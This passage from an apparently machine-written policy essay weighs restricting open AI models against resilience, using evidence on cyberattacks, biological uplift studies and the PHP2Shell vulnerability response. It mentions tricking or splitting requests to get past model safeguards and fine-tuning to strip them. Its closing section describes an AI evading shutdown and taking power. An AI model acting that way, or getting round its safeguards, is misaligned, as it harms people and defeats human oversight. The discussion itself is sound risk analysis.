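Most of these restrictions worked by making the restricted code or files less convenient to get. Foreigners used weak encryption because it came with their browsers, and New Jersey residents can no longer get gun files from the best-known publisher. After the ruling on DVD software, programmers kept sharing the code and printed it on T-shirts, but a company that sold DVD-copying programs in ordinary shops had to close in 2004. A ban on certain model weights would probably have a similar effect, as Mollick and MacCarthy expect.

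Counts of downloads or users can't show whether such a ban would also stop most dangerous people. Suppose 100,000 people would download a forbidden file, and one of them would use it for mass murder. A ban stops 95% of the others. If it also has a 95% chance of stopping the murderer, it prevents nearly all the danger. If the murderer is determined enough to find a copy anyway, it prevents none. There would be about 5,000 downloads in the first case and 5,001 in the second.

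Records of attacks would be better evidence, but they accumulate too slowly. If some group would cause a disaster every 20 years on average without a ban, there is a 37% chance that 20 years would pass without one even if the ban did nothing. If the ban halved the rate, the chance would be 61%. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the ban was working.

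## How much harm a small group could do, and whether defences can keep up

A ban's record can't show whether it stops the most dangerous people, so a government has to ask how much harm they could do if the ban doesn't stop them. Stopping most misuse is enough for fraud, because banks can refund the victims and police can catch the gang later, but it isn't enough for a pandemic, which nobody can undo.

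Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 groups could cause a disaster and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A rule that stops 90% of the groups leaves 100, and the chance falls to about 10%. But over ten years, those 100 groups make as many attempts as 1,000 groups make in one year, so the chance of at least one disaster in the decade is again about 63%.

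Defences such as vaccines or better software can also lower each group's chance of success. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one disaster.

| Each group's yearly chance | 1,000 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10% | 1% |

These figures treat each group's attempt as independent, which may be wrong, because nobody knows whether a small group could carry out such an attack at all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is impossible, and a 10% chance that it is possible and each group has a 1% chance of succeeding each year. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1% a year, but the yearly chance of a disaster is now 10% with 1,000 groups and 6% with 100. The rule removes less than half of the risk because, if the attack is possible, even 100 groups make it likely. A government therefore needs to know whether such an attack is feasible as well as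 how many people might try.

### What an open model adds

A government deciding whether to restrict an open model should count only the harm the model would add. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, calls this marginal risk. If 100 extortion gangs a year would succeed using search engines, closed models and hired experts, and 110 would succeed after a new open model is released, the model's marginal risk is the 10 extra successes.

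The marginal risk of an open model depends on what it is compared with. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss for OpenAI, they compared it with a version of the closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests. This version served as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. If companies get better at blocking these methods, attackers will get less from closed models, and the marginal risk of an open model will rise even if the model stays the same.

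Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with the alternatives. Casper and colleagues also consider it unclear how much more risk open models pose than closed ones. Arguments about marginal risk therefore often rest on guesses about what attackers could have done without open models.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

Most of the evidence on hacking comes from tests of what AI systems can do on their own. In an experiment published in December 2025, a Stanford-led team had AI agents and ten security professionals look for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 computers. The best agent, which used closed models, found nine real weaknesses and did better than nine of the ten professionals, though 18% of its reports were wrong.

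GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost far less than a specialist would normally charge, so a small group that can't afford a specialist could gain a lot from such an open model. The attacks have also made out of date an August 2025 judgement by Wallace and colleagues that even the leading models were well below OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking.

Such tests don't measure how many more attacks succeed in practice. A criminal also has to choose victims, avoid detection and collect the money. AI may help with all of these, but a test on a single program can't show how much.

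### Documented misuse of open models

The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns abusive images. In 2023 Britain's Internet Watch Foundation found nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child abuse in a month on one dark-web forum, where offenders mostly used open image models. The Oxford researchers' count of models made to imitate real people suggests the problem is much wider. Open models probably add a great deal of harm, because few people could make such realistic images by hand and the main closed services try to block them.

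There are fewer known cases of hacking with open models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malicious software that used an Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, to write the commands for finding and copying a victim's documents. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military hacking group. An ordinary programmer could have written the commands, so the model added little. The software used a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could block its access.

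A month later the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first AI-run ransomware, which used one of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. It turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that people had fine-tuned numerous open models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. The tools therefore exist, but their number is weak evidence of how much damage people do with them. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues observed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against taking this as proof of safety.

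Investigators are also less likely to notice misuse of open models than of closed ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic detected this by monitoring its customers' accounts, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

### Evidence on biological misuse

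Small groups have tried to make biological weapons before, mostly without success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but its attempts in the early 1990s to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. It then turned to the nerve gas sarin and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway. AI models would make such groups more dangerous if they could supply the skill the groups lack.

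AI models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). Novices with models also outscored experts who had used only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. About 90% of the participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If closed models gave such help anyway, an equally capable open model would have added little.

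Work in a real laboratory is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some participants could use AI models and others had only the internet, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. About 5% of the AI group completed the core of the process, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance.

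The trial does not rule out a substantial benefit. Only four people finished in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably have missed the effect even if AI had doubled the number who finished. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.6 times.

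Results from written tests are less reassuring about open models. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. But the laboratory trial suggests that knowing in theory how to fix a failed experiment is different from fixing one by hand.

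All these results concern models from 2025, and the best open models have since overtaken them. The laboratory trial is the best evidence that a novice with an AI model faces serious obstacles, but it can't show that this is still true with the models people can download now.

### Defence by head start

Defenders may be able to keep up if they get each new AI ability before attackers do. The strongest closed models come out some months before open models match them, and companies can give selected defenders access even earlier. This head start has to be long enough for defenders to find weaknesses, write fixes and install them before anyone can download a model that is equally good at finding those weaknesses.

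AI helps with the first two steps. A two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems searched widely used software for 63 flaws that the organisers had planted. They found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

An emergency in October 2026 tested the whole process. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by more than 70% of websites, could let a stranger run commands on a server. The flaws were nicknamed PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, frontier AI found them before attackers did.

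But an outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024, Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. Developers could not agree on a repair, because each option might slow PHP down or break other software, and nobody had shown how to use the flaw to take over a server. The work stalled repeatedly. Companies later began scanning PHP with AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported both flaws. AI mainly helped by making the danger so obvious that developers could no longer put off the repair.

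The repair took another 71 days. Closed models' lead over open ones is longer than that, especially in cybersecurity, but several people gave away part of the head start. Rumours spread on social media two days before the release. Calif mistakenly published a video of the attack working, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The PHP Foundation, which oversees the language, brought the release forward by a day to 21 October. The Foundation says that the security company Chainguard still published the repair early that morning, which let attackers study it while other users were waiting.

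At least one attacker also seems to have had a head start. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release, before the rumours began (InfoQ 2026, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*). Mass attempts started soon after the release (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). By 23 October the operators of a network of hijacked devices had joined in, although nobody had yet confirmed a successful break-in (Kovacs 2026, *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge*).

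Five days later, it was confirmed that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls after hitting targets in four countries (Corvin 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). The attackers were linked to China and had combined PHP2Shell with a second set of flaws, and two of their victims' machines belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government (Arghire 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls*). In late November, a related flaw reopened the same line of attack (Arghire 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

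The known damage is small for a flaw in software that most websites use. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. It is hard to tell, because the low toll could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the emergency response worked. Hundreds of websites went offline on the day of the release, and many others presumably installed the fix quickly.

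The last step, installing the repair, is the weakest. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, of which at least 758,000 used versions too old to receive the repair. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never get it. A longer head start would not help these systems. Attackers can locate the flaw by comparing the old code with the repaired code, which is much easier than finding it from scratch, so a downloaded model several months behind the leaders may be good enough.

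### Why biology is harder to defend

Once someone has written a software fix, copying it costs almost nothing, and millions of computers can install it within a day. Vaccines take much longer to reach people. Scientists designed one of the main COVID-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but large vaccination campaigns in Europe and America didn't begin until that December, and people in many poorer countries waited much longer. If infections kept doubling every five days, one case would become about a million in 100 days.

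A head start is also less useful when defenders don't know what to prepare for. Programmers can safely attack a copy of their own software and repair whatever breaks, but biologists can't safely test a possible pandemic virus on people, and making the virus to study it creates a new danger. Even if governments had several months' warning that open models would soon help people make pathogens, they could not vaccinate everyone against every possible pathogen.

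An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments can start on these measures now, and they would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Better ventilation and early detection of outbreaks would work against many diseases, including natural ones.

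Part of this defence is software, so a head start can help. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the programs that screen DNA orders often missed them. They told the suppliers before publishing, and updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. But screening protects people only if suppliers everywhere use it.

### Resilience or prevention

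Kapoor and Narayanan expect very capable models to remain widely available, and think governments should rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They announced a research organisation partly to work on this. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan 2026).

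Kapoor and Narayanan argue against relying on restriction because it is a single barrier. A cheaper way to train models could break it at any time, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more. Resilience spreads the protection over many institutions, so one failure matters less. They also think restrictions gain only a few months, because open models follow so closely, and that governments trying to maintain them would have to keep demanding more power.

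Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders came out ahead because they had the same tools and better access to the systems they were testing. But in the early days of the internet, teenagers brought down leading shopping sites before defences improved, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the change to AI to be smooth either. They are particularly worried about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which have little capacity to defend themselves.

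Scher and colleagues think resilience is worthwhile but not enough. They expect AI to make some attacks, possibly including biological ones, cheap and extremely hard to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage first. For example, AI may be able to attack power grids and hospitals before anyone has used it to secure them all. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for. The researchers think it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

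That confidence seems too high for the models small groups have now, since biological attacks still require laboratory work and most hacking does repairable damage. But a record of successful adaptation can't rule out an exception, and Kapoor and Narayanan don't explain what governments should do if they find an attack that no affordable defence can stop. Delaying a model's release by even a few months could be valuable in that case.

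Resilience has a practical advantage over restriction because it protects people from models already in circulation. But it needs many institutions to act, and the PHP developers' two-year delay shows how badly even a small, expert one can respond. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record on this kind of work, and see that as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking. However, a government that expects to fail at building resilience has a stronger case for restricting the next release.

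### Losing control of an AI

A small group could also cause a disaster by accident, by building an AI that it can't control. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about this loss of control, rather than misuse. An AI capable enough to take power from humanity might kill people to stop them from building rival AIs, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Resilience would be of limited use, because it depends on people surviving the first failure and learning from it.

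A well-meaning hobbyist might destroy civilisation by mistake, for example by removing a model's safeguards to make it more useful, giving it a goal and leaving it running unattended. Bostrom's estimate of how many people would want to destroy civilisation doesn't include people who might do it by mistake. The threat of prison would also do less to prevent such an accident than to prevent an attack.

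For now, an AI that gets money and computers and evades people trying to shut it down seems unlikely to come first from a small group. The leading companies will probably have systems capable of this long before anyone can build one on modest hardware. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were OpenAI's. But a small group could get there sooner by post-training an open model that was already close to having these abilities.

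Secure computers would make it harder for a runaway AI to spread, just as they make it harder for a human hacker to break in. The companies' stronger systems might also help find it and shut it down, but only if the companies still controlled those systems.
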